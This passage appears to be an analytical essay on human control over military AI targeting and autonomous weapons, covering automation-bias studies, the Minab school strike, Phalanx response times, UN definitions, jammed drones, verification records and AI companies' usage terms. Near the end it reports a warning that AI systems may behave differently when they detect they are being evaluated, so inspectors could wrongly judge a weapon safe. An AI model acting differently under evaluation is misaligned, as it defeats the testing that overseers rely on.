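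*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; journal version 2024) is the largest study on a military task. It tested 9,000 adults in the United States, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden, the United Kingdom, China and Russia. Participants had to tell their own country's military aircraft from an enemy's by the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the tail. After five practice rounds, they classified ten aircraft. They had seven or ten seconds for each, and part of the picture was sometimes hidden.

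In most rounds, participants gave a first answer and then received a recommendation, which they could follow or ignore. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether it had been tested extensively or was still being tested, and whether its advice was correct. In the remaining rounds, participants received no advice.

Horowitz and Kahn found that people with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to it. Automation bias appeared among those who knew a little and levelled off among those who knew the most. The results also depended on how difficult the task was and how competent the adviser was said to be. A little knowledge may therefore be riskier than none, which matters if an army proposes a short course as its safeguard.

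Three years after that survey, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). They compared the cadets with 702 original participants aged 25 or under who had attended university. They measured automation bias using only the easier rounds, in which a careful person could check the AI's advice against the picture.

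The cadets behaved roughly as one would want officers to. When the AI was wrong, they had an estimated 8.3% chance of switching to its answer, against 18.2% for the public, after adjusting for differences such as practice scores. They also changed their minds nearly twice as often when the adviser had supposedly been tested extensively (8.5% of rounds against 4.6%). Whether the adviser was a human or a machine made almost no difference to them.

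The study's figures on aversion are harder to interpret. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of 516 rounds, and the public did so about as often. But 516 is close to the total number of easier rounds with AI advice, so many of these rejections seem to come from cadets whose first answer was already right and who had no reason to switch.

*Black Box Warfare*, published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in July 2026, reports two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel and a detailed replica of a decision-support system for targeting. Shereshevsky (2026), one of the researchers, writes in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the software. The gap was widest when the strike would cause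 heavy harm to civilians, and it disappeared when participants got more detailed information. The team found no automation bias.

This is the best evidence so far against the assumption that soldiers simply obey the computer. But it measures willingness to approve strikes, and someone who approves fewer isn't necessarily rejecting the ones that should be rejected. Schneier (2026), *AI for Military Support*, reproduces the abstract, and a reader there who had gone through the results noted that participants who felt more vengeful towards the adversary approved more strikes. If that is right, some of the variation in approvals had nothing to do with the quality of the target.

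Findings from studies outside the military are also mixed. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, for tasks in which they had no stake. Evidence of automation bias was much weaker or absent when experts did something like their normal work. The Australian Army Research Centre went beyond surveys and ran realistic simulations in which people used an AI tool. It concluded that people may sometimes give the tool's data no weight.

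### What a laboratory leaves out

These experiments can show that people differ, and that training, incentives and information probably affect how well they use advice. They are much weaker evidence about how often a crew in combat would catch a mistake.

One difference is that participants in the aircraft task commit to an answer before they see the machine's. The Patriot crew could not do this, because the first thing they saw was a symbol that already included the classification. It is easier to stick to one's own answer than to form an independent one after seeing the computer's.

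The advice was also wrong about half the time, whereas armed forces try to buy systems that are nearly always right. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make significantly more automation bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varies. A crew that has seen 500 correct alerts may be worse at spotting a false one than a student using the system for the first time. So the experiments may underestimate automation bias with the most accurate systems.

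The cadets also faced lower stakes than operators in combat. They received a tiny amount of course credit for a survey that took about 12 minutes, and they were in no danger. Fear could make an operator in combat more likely to fire in self-defence, or more cautious when civilians might die.

Finally, the West Point study tested only errors of commission, in which people act on wrong advice. It could not test errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the system hasn't prompted them. When a weapon waits for approval, its operator is mainly prone to errors of commission. A supervisor's failure to stop a weapon is closer to an error of omission, and the main military experiments don't measure it.

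### Targets proposed by software in Gaza and Iran

The most disputed claim about rubber-stamp approval concerns Lavender, a decision-support system like Habsora that Israel has used in Gaza to help identify suspected combatants. According to a passage from *Black Box Warfare* that a reader quoted under Schneier's post, Lavender identified more than 37,000 targets in the early weeks of the campaign. The paper cites reports that many operators approved its suggestions in as little as 20 seconds.

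At 20 seconds each, one person could approve all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. At ten minutes each, it would take about three years. A short check is tempting because it saves so much time, but these figures don't show what the check involved. Twenty seconds could be enough for a final signature if analysts had already examined each name, but if nobody had, the check was the only human judgement made.

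An article in the legal journal *JUSTICE* explains the Israeli army's principle that only a military commander can make the final decision to use force. The principle doesn't answer the criticism, because a commander who spends 20 seconds on a target still makes the final decision.

Kahn and colleagues, citing later reporting in the *Washington Post*, think the claim that operators had only seconds was likely incorrect, and that the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence Israeli commanders were willing to accept. Even if they are right, the human role may be more limited than "final decision" suggests. Suppose a commander accepts any match above a certain score, knowing that one in ten will be wrong. That is an important human decision about a class of people, but it does not protect the individual whom the system has mistaken for a fighter.

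American officials have used similar language about the war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. In DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* (2026), Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US Central Command, promised that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". He also said that AI tools could do in seconds work that used to take hours, and sometimes days.

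The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* (2026), by an Air Force officer, gives totals of over 1,000 targets in the first day and over 13,000 in 38 days. The first day's total averages one target every 86 seconds. Many people worked in parallel and staff had prepared targets beforehand, so this average isn't the time anyone spent on each decision.

Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* (2026) broadcast a more direct comparison by Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of Palantir. Palantir makes the Maven Smart System, the main American targeting software. Sankar said that planning about 1,000 targets for the 2003 Iraq war took 50 to 100 people six months, and that one person has now planned about 2,000 in two weeks. That would be about five minutes per target, if the person worked 12 hours every day. Sankar was promoting his product, and his numbers are inconsistent.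 He claimed a fifty-fold gain in productivity, but his own figures imply more than a thousand-fold. Still, if those figures are even roughly right, very little human attention can go into preparing each target.

The clearest known failure came on the first day, when two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the town of Minab, killing more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) draws on accounts from officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation. The school stood on land that had been part of a military compound, and the main intelligence database still listed it as a Revolutionary Guard facility. Satellite images from 2018 showed play markings and a soccer pitch. One analyst had noticed changes as early as 2019, but recorded them in a system that wasn't connected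 to the main one.

According to these officials, staff entered the site into Maven with its old classification, and it became a recommended target for the first day. Preparing lists of proposed targets took hours in past wars, but Maven cut much of that work to several minutes. Some personnel relied too much on the software and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

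Automation bias may have contributed to this, but it was at most one of several causes. The false entry was years old. The Pentagon had also cut its teams for preventing civilian harm by about 90%, leaving one person at Central Command. Nobody from those teams reviewed the site, though a review might not have caught the error. A United Nations inquiry found that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target. The Pentagon declined to comment on that finding.

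Former officials told O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, that the systems had largely performed as programmed, while the people behind them may be unable to keep up. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, found that civilian harm rose when the US military introduced Maven in Somalia, before the Iran war, and found no evidence that the system reduced harm. The timing alone doesn't prove that Maven caused the rise.

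None of these systems is an autonomous weapon under the UN text or US policy, because a person formally decides on each target. The Minab school was even a "specific target" that people had picked out by its location. But these systems are still relevant to what intervention means. If a person's approval is enough to keep a weapon out of the category, governments need to know what approval accomplishes when software proposes targets faster than people can examine them. Armed forces now have more experience of this with targeting software than with any other system.

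Minab also shows that an attack can involve plenty of human intervention and still have no effective check. Many people handle a target before launch, and each can act on the attack, but each may assume that someone else, or the software, has confirmed what the building is. Another approval at the end would probably have changed nothing unless the approver had looked at a recent photograph.

Speed also matters when the targets are lawful. Shereshevsky compares a human-led process that finds 100 lawful targets in a year with an AI system that finds 50 in a day. Armies have often held back from lawful attacks partly because they lacked the capacity to strike everything. An officer who approves 50 lawful targets a day might make no mistakes and still authorize far more destruction.

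### Weapons that fire unless someone stops them

With ships' last-ditch defences, the default is to fire unless a person intervenes. After Egyptian missile boats sank the Israeli destroyer *Eilat* in 1967, navies worried that crews could not react in time to missiles flying low over the sea. The US Navy accepted the Phalanx, one such defence, into service at the end of the 1970s. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of air defence systems, cites an estimate that over 45 states operate about 2,000 similar close-in weapons.

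Air defences usually have a manual mode, in which an operator authorises each launch, and an automatic mode, in which they fire on their own within programmed limits. The manufacturer's brochure, General Dynamics' *Phalanx Close-In Weapon System* (2024), advertises that the gun can autonomously search for, detect, evaluate, track and engage a target, then assess whether it has destroyed it. Sailors make their main choice when they turn on the automatic mode. After that, they can only let the gun work or halt it.

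The US Navy created close-in weapons systems for automated responses that "exceed human reaction times", according to its official article *Close-in Weapons Systems* (Kunstmann, 2025). A gun that waited for a sailor's approval would often fire too late.

A rough time budget shows how little time there is. If a missile flies at 850 metres a second, about two and a half times the speed of sound, and the ship's radar detects it 10 kilometres away, it will arrive in just under 12 seconds. Apart from the missile's speed and distance, the figures in the table are illustrative assumptions, not specifications of any real weapon.

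| What has to happen | Seconds used | Seconds left |
|---|---|---|
| The radar detects the missile at 10 km | 0 | 11.8 |
| The gun must destroy it at least 1 km from the ship | 1.2 | 10.6 |
| The computer tracks and classifies it | 3.0 | 7.6 |
| The shells fly 1 km at 1,000 metres a second | 1.0 | 6.6 |
| The gun keeps firing long enough to score a hit | 2.0 | 4.6 |
| A sailor notices the alert and moves a hand to the button | 1.5 | 3.1 |

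The sailor has about three seconds to think. In that time he might recognise something he was already expecting, such as a helicopter due to land on the ship, but he can't call another ship or ask whether an aircraft's identification equipment has failed.

The result is very sensitive to distance and speed. Let *D* be the distance at detection and *v* the missile's speed, in metres and metres a second. With the other assumptions unchanged, the thinking time in seconds is

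(*D* − 1,000) / *v* − 7.5.

If the radar detects the same missile at 5 kilometres, the time left for approval is about minus 2.8 seconds, so a gun that waited for approval would fire too late. If the missile flies at 300 metres a second and the radar detects it at 10 kilometres, the sailor has 22.5 seconds. A slow drone might leave minutes. Some attacks are therefore too fast for a person to approve the response, but others are not, and a navy that leaves the gun in automatic mode against slow targets needs a justification other than speed.

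According to National Security Journal, a Phalanx in the Red Sea destroyed a Houthi missile that had got past a destroyer's other defences and come within a mile of the ship. At 300 metres a second, a missile covers a mile in a little over five seconds. According to the same article, a Phalanx once fired on a friendly American jet.

In the illustration, a sailor who wants to stop the gun before it fires also has about three seconds. After that he can only limit the damage. The Phalanx can fire 4,500 rounds a minute, so if he stops it one second late, it will already have fired 75 rounds. At that rate it would empty its 1,550-round magazine in about 21 seconds.

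*Meaning-less Human Control* argues that at this speed a required approval can become, in practice, a veto with a time limit. That isn't literally true, since a weapon in manual mode doesn't fire if its crew does nothing, but it describes the Patriot crew's situation quite well. Their training made firing the normal response to that symbol, so they would have needed a special reason to hold back.

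The same study calls the operator's role in particular targeting decisions essentially meaningless, and warns that decades of using these weapons have shaped what governments consider appropriate, without public debate. That is a fair warning about extending the practice to other weapons. But "essentially meaningless" seems too harsh for the Phalanx at sea, where the crew controls when the gun is in automatic mode and can often keep friendly aircraft away. Most of the useful human work happens before the alert, and the stop button is a backup.

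### Whether letting a weapon fire is an intervention

Suppose a sailor watches a Phalanx gun track an incoming missile, with her hand beside the button that stops the gun. She sees nothing wrong, so she does nothing, and the gun fires. Did she intervene in the attack?

The answer is arguably yes. She was paying attention, understood the situation and could have prevented the shot. If she had recognised a friendly jet, she would have pressed the button, so what the gun did depended on her judgement. People sometimes decide by not acting, as when a doctor examines a patient and decides against surgery. If she had recognised the jet and let the gun fire anyway, hardly anyone would accept her inaction as an excuse.

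One argument that an operator who watches an attack without stopping it has not intervened is that the gun would have fired in the same way if she had been asleep, and the record of the engagement would look the same. If doing nothing counts as intervening, then any weapon with a stop button involves human intervention whenever someone sits near the button, and a government could take a weapon out of the autonomous category by installing a stop button. The US definition avoids this by counting supervised weapons as autonomous.

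The second answer is better, and the way people assign blame supports it. A lifeguard who stays in her chair while she watches a swimmer drown has supervised the swimmer but has not intervened. People blame her for failing to intervene, and that complaint would make no sense if sitting still were an intervention. The sailor likewise makes a decision and is responsible for it without intervening in that attack. Her supervision is still valuable over many attacks if she would stop the wrong ones.

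Responsibility for inaction may be weaker in practice than in theory. Kahn and colleagues cite psychological research in which people consistently judged harmful inaction less severely than harmful action, even when the outcome was the same. A supervisor has a reason not to intervene if she knows that people will blame her for halting the gun just before a missile hits, but will mostly excuse her for letting it fire on a friendly aircraft.

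### Attacks that people stopped

Operators do sometimes prevent wrong attacks, but good evidence is scarce. The Register quotes someone who was in a room with a Patriot crew when a technician from the manufacturer, Raytheon, burst in and shouted "Don't shoot! Don't shoot!" The quotation doesn't make clear whether the crew was about to fire. If it was, someone from outside the crew saved the aircraft because he knew something the crew didn't.

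Operators may stop mistaken attacks more often than the few recorded cases suggest. A wrong attack leaves wreckage and bodies, and usually leads to an inquiry. When a crew dismisses a false alert, there may be nothing to investigate, and nobody writes a report. Counting only famous accidents would make operators appear to approve attacks without checking them, even if they caught 99 errors out of 100.

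A crew may realise that an attack is a mistake too late to stop it. On 21 December 2024, the American cruiser *Gettysburg* shot down one US Navy jet over the Red Sea and narrowly missed another. Seck (2025), in *Five minutes of chaos*, reports that the Navy has a codeword, "Bittersweet", for a possible attack on its own side, but commanders saw the danger too late for the call to prevent the shootdown. An investigation found the loss entirely avoidable and blamed miscommunication, rushed training and failed equipment. The cruiser fired two missiles within about a minute, so most of the chances to save the jet came before it fired.

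Operators can also override a machine that is right. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a civilian airliner. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, overrode it with their own mistaken judgement. By any ordinary standard those sailors intervened, yet the passengers would have lived if the crew had deferred to the computer.

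Software can also catch people's mistakes. After Minab, Palantir added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. A person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that it had already caught some anomalies. The function could prevent another mistake like the one at Minab, but it could also make tired staff more likely to assume that the software has done the checking.

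Armed forces could use their own records to assess how well people review recommended attacks. Targeting software can log every recommendation that a person rejects, and reviewers could later check a sample of rejected and approved recommendations to see which were right. Without such figures, a government that cites its officers' approval as proof of human control may be relying on a formality.

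## Whether to judge what a weapon can do or how it is used

Suppose a navy buys a gun with two settings. One requires a sailor to approve each shot, and the other lets the gun fire at anything that matches its target profiles. If autonomy depends on what a weapon can do, the gun is always autonomous, but if it depends on how people use the weapon, the gun is autonomous only while the crew uses the second setting.

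The answer affects which rules can work. A rule that requires special testing for autonomous weapons has to apply before the navy puts the gun on a ship, when nobody has chosen a setting yet. But a limit on how long an autonomous weapon may search has no purpose on a day when a sailor approves every shot.

### The tank-seeking missile

In a statement to the UN expert group, the United States (2020) described a missile that can recognise, select and attack enemy tanks. The US military classes the missile as semi-autonomous when an operator identifies a specific tank and fires the missile at it. It classes the missile as autonomous, although the technical characteristics are the same, when the operator identifies no particular tank and sends the missile to loiter over an area, where it selects and attacks tanks by itself.

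Some states had made the common objection that autonomous weapons are inherently unpredictable. The United States delegation used the example to ask whether these states were describing the weapons or making assumptions about how people would use them. The question was reasonable, because a missile fired at one identified tank a kilometre away may be about as predictable as an older guided missile, but the same missile is much less predictable if it spends hours looking for tanks.

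The classification follows from the overlap between the two US definitions. The missile can select its own targets in both scenarios, but it counts as semi-autonomous when it "is intended to only engage" targets an operator has selected. The United States explained in its 2024 submission that its definitions focus on "the purpose or function for which the machine is being used".

The missile's classification therefore depends on the words "is intended to." The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) leaves them out and describes semi-autonomous weapons as those that "only engage" targets a human operator has selected. Under that wording, the missile would not be semi-autonomous even when the operator has picked a tank, because it can attack other targets.

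The same primer states that the United States is not known to have lethal autonomous weapon systems in its inventory, although the US definition covers the Phalanx. That statement presumably excludes supervised weapons, but a reader who relied on the primer alone would underestimate how common autonomous weapons are.

Intended use is also hard to determine. The senior review of autonomous weapons takes place before any operator uses the missile, so officials can only consider how the armed forces plan to use it. If the forces plan to fire it only at identified tanks, it skips the review. A year later, a commander who is losing a battle might send it to loiter, and the forces would then be using an autonomous weapon that nobody had reviewed as one. They could prevent this by locking the loitering mode, but that would protect civilians by limiting what the missile can do, whatever the forces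 intend.

### What "is capable of" means in the UN text

The UN group chose wording that seems to favour capability. Its drafts of December 2025 and June 2026 covered systems that "can" identify, select and engage a target, and by September the phrase was "is capable of". According to the United Nations transcript, the chair said for the record before the group adopted its report that these words apply to everything that follows them in paragraph 25. He added that the characterization does not depend on a system's design purpose or primary function, and that the group had considered such proposals but not adopted them.

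China and India had made such proposals a few days earlier. The United Nations (2026) transcript of 31 August records that China wanted the paragraph to cover systems that are both designed to kill people and capable of doing so. India thought "designed to" was more appropriate but did not insist on it. Switzerland objected that the phrase would shift attention from what a system can do to its stated design purpose. That afternoon, Ireland called the phrase a loophole.

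The CCW's protocol on incendiary weapons already defines weapons by their design purpose. It covers only those "primarily designed" to set fire to objects or burn people, so white phosphorus shells designed mainly to make smoke can fall outside it, although white phosphorus burns people too. When China made its proposal, the chair was hesitant about "designed to" and joked that the protocol with such wording was not his favourite. India later said that the protocol's wording had led to disputes, but argued that "designed to" without "primarily" would be different.

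Switzerland and Ireland had the better argument. A manufacturer's sales documents could describe the missile as a weapon for identified tanks, with a loitering mode for emergencies. If the category depended on design purpose, that description might exclude the missile, even if the buyer used the loitering mode every day.

### Systems that move in and out of the category

Paragraph 25 also excludes a system when the people planning, deciding upon or carrying out an attack determine the specific target. This exclusion doesn't fit easily with a test of capability, because whether somebody determined the target can change from one launch to the next while a missile's capability stays the same.

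One way to reconcile the two is to apply the exclusion to each attack separately. The missile would fall outside the category when an operator picks a tank and within it when an operator sends it to loiter, much as in American practice. Italy seems to have read the text this way. Its delegate welcomed the exclusion because it limited a future instrument to "cases in which human operators do not intervene in defining the object". The Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), a shorter version of Sari's argument, also supports this reading, as it holds that if people select the specific target, the system is no longer selecting it autonomously.

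Alternatively, the exclusion could apply only to types of system that can never do more than attack targets people have determined. This fits the chair's remark that what matters is what a system can do. But it would make the exclusion almost pointless. A weapon that can't select targets doesn't meet the main clause, so it doesn't need the exclusion. Most fire-and-forget missiles that find their target after launch would not qualify for it, because a crew could always fire one without a particular target in mind. Brazil said the exclusion was meant for these missiles.

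The table applies both readings to the American missile. The entries are inferences from the wording, not official positions.

| How people use the missile | US practice | UN text, attack by attack | UN text, by type of system |
|---|---|---|---|
| At a tank the operator has identified | Semi-autonomous | Outside | Inside |
| To loiter and find tanks | Autonomous | Inside | Inside |
| At an identified tank, with permission to pick another if that one disappears | Doubtful | Inside, at least once it picks another | Inside |
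| In a version that cannot pick a tank by itself | Semi-autonomous | Outside | Outside |

The attack-by-attack reading is probably better, because lawyers usually avoid readings that leave a clause without effect. The chair's emphasis on capability still counts against it, and he did not explain how the two fit together. States may well disagree about this when they write the instrument.

Some rules become difficult to apply if systems can move in and out of the category. A testing requirement, for example, can't apply to a missile only when an army plans to let it loiter. New Zealand's delegate came close to a solution on 31 August by asking states to read the exclusion narrowly and not to treat the excluded "systems or uses" as exempt from otherwise relevant safeguards.

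A treaty could build on this by basing some rules on what a weapon can do and others on how it is used. Duties to test a weapon, review its legality and train its users would apply to every system capable of selecting targets. Limits on the area and duration of a search would apply only to attacks in which nobody had determined the target. An army would have to test the missile as an autonomous weapon even if it hoped to fire it only at identified tanks, but the search limits would not apply to flights in which the missile did not search for a target.

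The agreed text makes it harder to judge a weapon by what it can do. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) reports that the final version dropped its references to design and development after Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes to the draft. A test of capability is most useful in rules on design, because engineers design a weapon before anyone uses it. The text did keep legal reviews, since Türkiye referred to them in its closing statement.

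### When jamming cuts the link

The third row of the table describes a realistic case. Sari notes that users of the SPICE-250 can set a policy on whether it may engage secondary targets. A weapon with such a policy might switch from attacking a target people chose to choosing one itself, without further human input.

Jamming can have the same effect on a drone. Suppose a pilot steers a small armed drone by watching the picture from its camera. An enemy jammer cuts the radio link, and the drone's software takes over. There are several things it might do:

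- It follows a truck that the pilot marked before the link failed, and hits it.
- It loses sight of the marked truck behind some trees, then attacks a truck that comes out on the other side.
- It searches for any vehicle that matches a stored profile, because the pilot hadn't marked anything.
- It turns back or lands.

When the drone follows the marked truck, the software only steers. At 100 kilometres an hour, the drone covers the last 500 metres in 18 seconds, so the pilot's information is still recent when it hits. When the drone searches for any matching vehicle, the software selects the target, and the pilot may know nothing about it. The truck behind the trees is harder to classify because it could be the one the pilot chose or another that was parked there, which the software would have selected without anyone intending it to.

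US policy makes nearly the same distinction. Under Directive 3000.09, semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms must not select and engage new targets if they lose communications, though they may still attack targets that an authorised operator has already selected. The drone may therefore follow the marked truck but not search for another. The rule doesn't resolve what happened behind the trees, which depends on how well the software can tell two trucks apart.

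Ukraine's armed forces have a strong reason to want drones that follow a marked target. In a March 2025 CSIS report, *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, Kateryna Bondar wrote that autonomous navigation had raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. A drone can achieve most of this gain without choosing targets itself, if it keeps flying towards the marked target after the pilot loses the video feed.

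The evidence for drones that find new targets is thinner. Ukrainian intelligence attributes this ability to Russia's V2U. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) states that autonomous weapons "are now being deployed to the battlefield" and names Ukraine as an example. The campaign was more careful before the UN group, where it referred to reports of the use and testing of systems that "could detect and kill people autonomously". The word "could" describes only a capability. Engineers who take apart a captured drone may learn that its software can find targets, but not whether a pilot marked the target in a particular strike.

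A drone that can follow a truck its pilot has marked may need little change to find one itself, since it already has a camera, a computer and some software that recognises vehicles. The Congressional Research Service notes that armed forces expect autonomous weapons to be useful where the enemy disrupts communications. A drone that cannot find its own target is wasted if the pilot loses the link before marking one.

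At the UN, Türkiye argued that systems facing jamming or cyber attack need "limited autonomy to complete their mission" or to defend themselves. Completing a mission could mean hitting the truck that the pilot marked or hitting any truck. According to INHR, an organisation that runs expert dialogues among states with military AI, the draft text called for human authorisation of substantial changes to mission parameters. Switching from following one truck to searching for others seems substantial, and somebody would have to authorise it before launch because nobody can do so once the link is lost. Türkiye's statement that prior authorisation is enough would then cover the search as well.

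If a drone can both follow a target the pilot has marked and search for its own, then on the attack-by-attack reading the enemy's jammer may determine whether an attack is autonomous. If the link fails seconds before the pilot would have marked a truck, the software picks one instead. The crew's duties can't sensibly depend on a jammer that they don't control and may not know about.

It would be better to judge the drone at launch, by what it may do on that flight with the modes the crew has switched on. A crew that enables the search mode as a backup has accepted that the drone may pick its own target, and should plan for this, for example by keeping it away from villages. If the crew has disabled the mode, the drone can at most follow. This tests only the capability that people have enabled. It would also classify the navy's gun sensibly on each of the two days, provided the automatic setting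 really is off when the crew uses the other one.

### What an inspector can find out

Anyone outside the armed forces would find it difficult to establish whether a crew enabled a mode. The tank-seeking missile looks the same before launch, and leaves much the same wreckage, whether or not an operator picked the tank. An inspector could not tell which happened by examining its sensor, computer and warhead. *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (News, 2026) makes a similar point about current wars, in which public information does not always establish how far people were involved in an attack.

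Capability has an advantage as a test because an inspector can at least examine a weapon before anyone uses it. But software makes capability harder to define. Suppose a government sells a remotely piloted drone without a search mode, but holds back a software update that would add one. If "capable" covers anything an update could add, the category will include almost every armed drone with a camera and a good enough computer. If it covers only the installed software, a government can keep a drone out of the category by withholding the update until a war begins.

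Under American firearms law, a weapon is a machine gun if it fires automatically or someone can readily restore it to do so, even if its owner has switched it to single shots. A treaty could likewise cover weapons that a unit in the field can readily make autonomous, for instance by changing a setting or loading an existing update. "Readily" is vague too, but it is easier to judge how much work it takes to change a weapon than what its owners intend.

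Testing also has limits. INHR warned the UN group that AI systems may behave differently when they detect that they are being evaluated. The warning concerned agentic systems, which plan and act over many steps, and is probably of little relevance to a Harpy, which matches radar signals. It could matter for the more capable software that armed forces are now buying, because an inspector might see a weapon wait for approval on the test range and wrongly conclude that it always waits.

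### Records of human authorization

Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann, physicists who worked with ICRAC, proposed looking for evidence of the human decision instead. Their paper *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013) calls for each state to record every attack made with a remotely operated weapon, including the images and data the operator saw and what the operator did. Each state would keep its own records, because they might reveal military secrets.

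A computer would then calculate a hash from the recording. A hash is a short code that changes if somebody alters even one pixel, and nobody can work out the contents of the recording from it. The state would give the hash to a treaty organisation soon after the attack. If another government later complained about the attack, the state would show the recording to investigators, who would calculate the hash again. If the two codes matched, they would know that nobody had changed the recording since the state handed over the code.

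The scheme would make it much harder to claim falsely afterwards that a human operator was involved. It would also produce some evidence about the quality of the decision, since a recording shows how long the operator looked at the target and what was on the screen. For example, the recordings would clearly show if an officer had approved 200 strikes and spent only 20 seconds on each.

But a matching hash can't show that a recording was honest when the state made it. An army could film an operator pretending to approve an attack that the software has already begun. A recording also can't show what the operator understood. A soldier who presses a button whenever a lamp lights would have a recorded approval for every shot. And the scheme doesn't help with an attack that has no record unless investigators can first prove whose weapon it was, since a state could claim that the weapon was an ordinary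 shell.

For the jammed drone, the control room recording would show whether the pilot marked the truck before the link failed, but not whether the drone hit that truck or another one. That information is only on the drone, which usually destroys itself in the attack. The records would therefore be more useful for weapons that need approval at the moment of firing than for weapons that fly on alone.

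Governments are also not close to accepting such inspections. According to Human Rights Watch, the UN group's final report no longer refers to traceability, the ability to reconstruct afterwards how a system came to act. Türkiye stated for the record that nothing in the report should require states to share source code or training data. The scheme could still be useful within one country, where a military prosecutor can demand the recordings and the army has its own reasons to find out what went wrong.

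### The terms that AI companies set

Companies that supply AI models to armed forces face the same choice between capability and use, because a general-purpose model can help write a report or pick a target. In February 2026, the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, clashed over how the models could be used. The Pentagon wanted to be free to use them for any lawful purpose. In a public statement on 26 February, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to allow their use for mass domestic surveillance or in fully autonomous weapons.

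Amodei described fully autonomous weapons as those that take people out of the loop entirely and automate selecting and engaging targets. He thought such weapons might one day be critical for national defence, but objected to them because current models were not reliable enough to run them. He did not object to partially autonomous weapons like those in Ukraine. The Pentagon responded by declaring Anthropic a risk to its supply chain.

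OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within days. The contract wording it published allows the company's system to be used for all lawful purposes, and prohibits the system from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control.

Both limits concern use, but they rule out very different things. Suppose an AI model ran the tank-seeking missile. Both companies' terms would let an operator fire it at an identified tank. If senior officials had approved the weapon and a commander then sent it to loiter over an empty desert, Anthropic's limit would forbid that use, while OpenAI's clause would forbid it only if some rule required human control over that attack.

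Such a rule is hard to find in American policy. The directive requires appropriate levels of human judgment but not a person in the loop, and the United States told the UN in 2024 that it does not use terms like "meaningful human control" in its own policies. Read literally, OpenAI's clause might therefore exclude very little. It could be read more generously by treating the human judgment the directive requires as a form of human control, but the Pentagon would still decide how much judgment is appropriate.

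A conditional limit has two advantages. The supplier follows rules made by elected governments instead of substituting its own judgement, and it doesn't have to define a fully autonomous weapon, which governments have failed to do for over a decade. Anthropic's limit depends on such a definition, and Amodei's definition is narrower than the American one. The US military counts a supervised Phalanx as autonomous, but its crew is not out of the loop entirely, so Anthropic's limit would probably not apply to a similar gun that used Claude.

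OpenAI also relied on a technical restriction. It said its models would be available only through the cloud and so could not power fully autonomous weapons, which need a model on board. This limits what the weapon can do regardless of anyone's intentions, and it should work for the jammed drone, which loses the model when it loses the link. It is less effective while the link holds, because a model in a data centre could pick a tank and send its position to a drone. If the two "operate together" in the sense of the UN text, they form a single weapon system.
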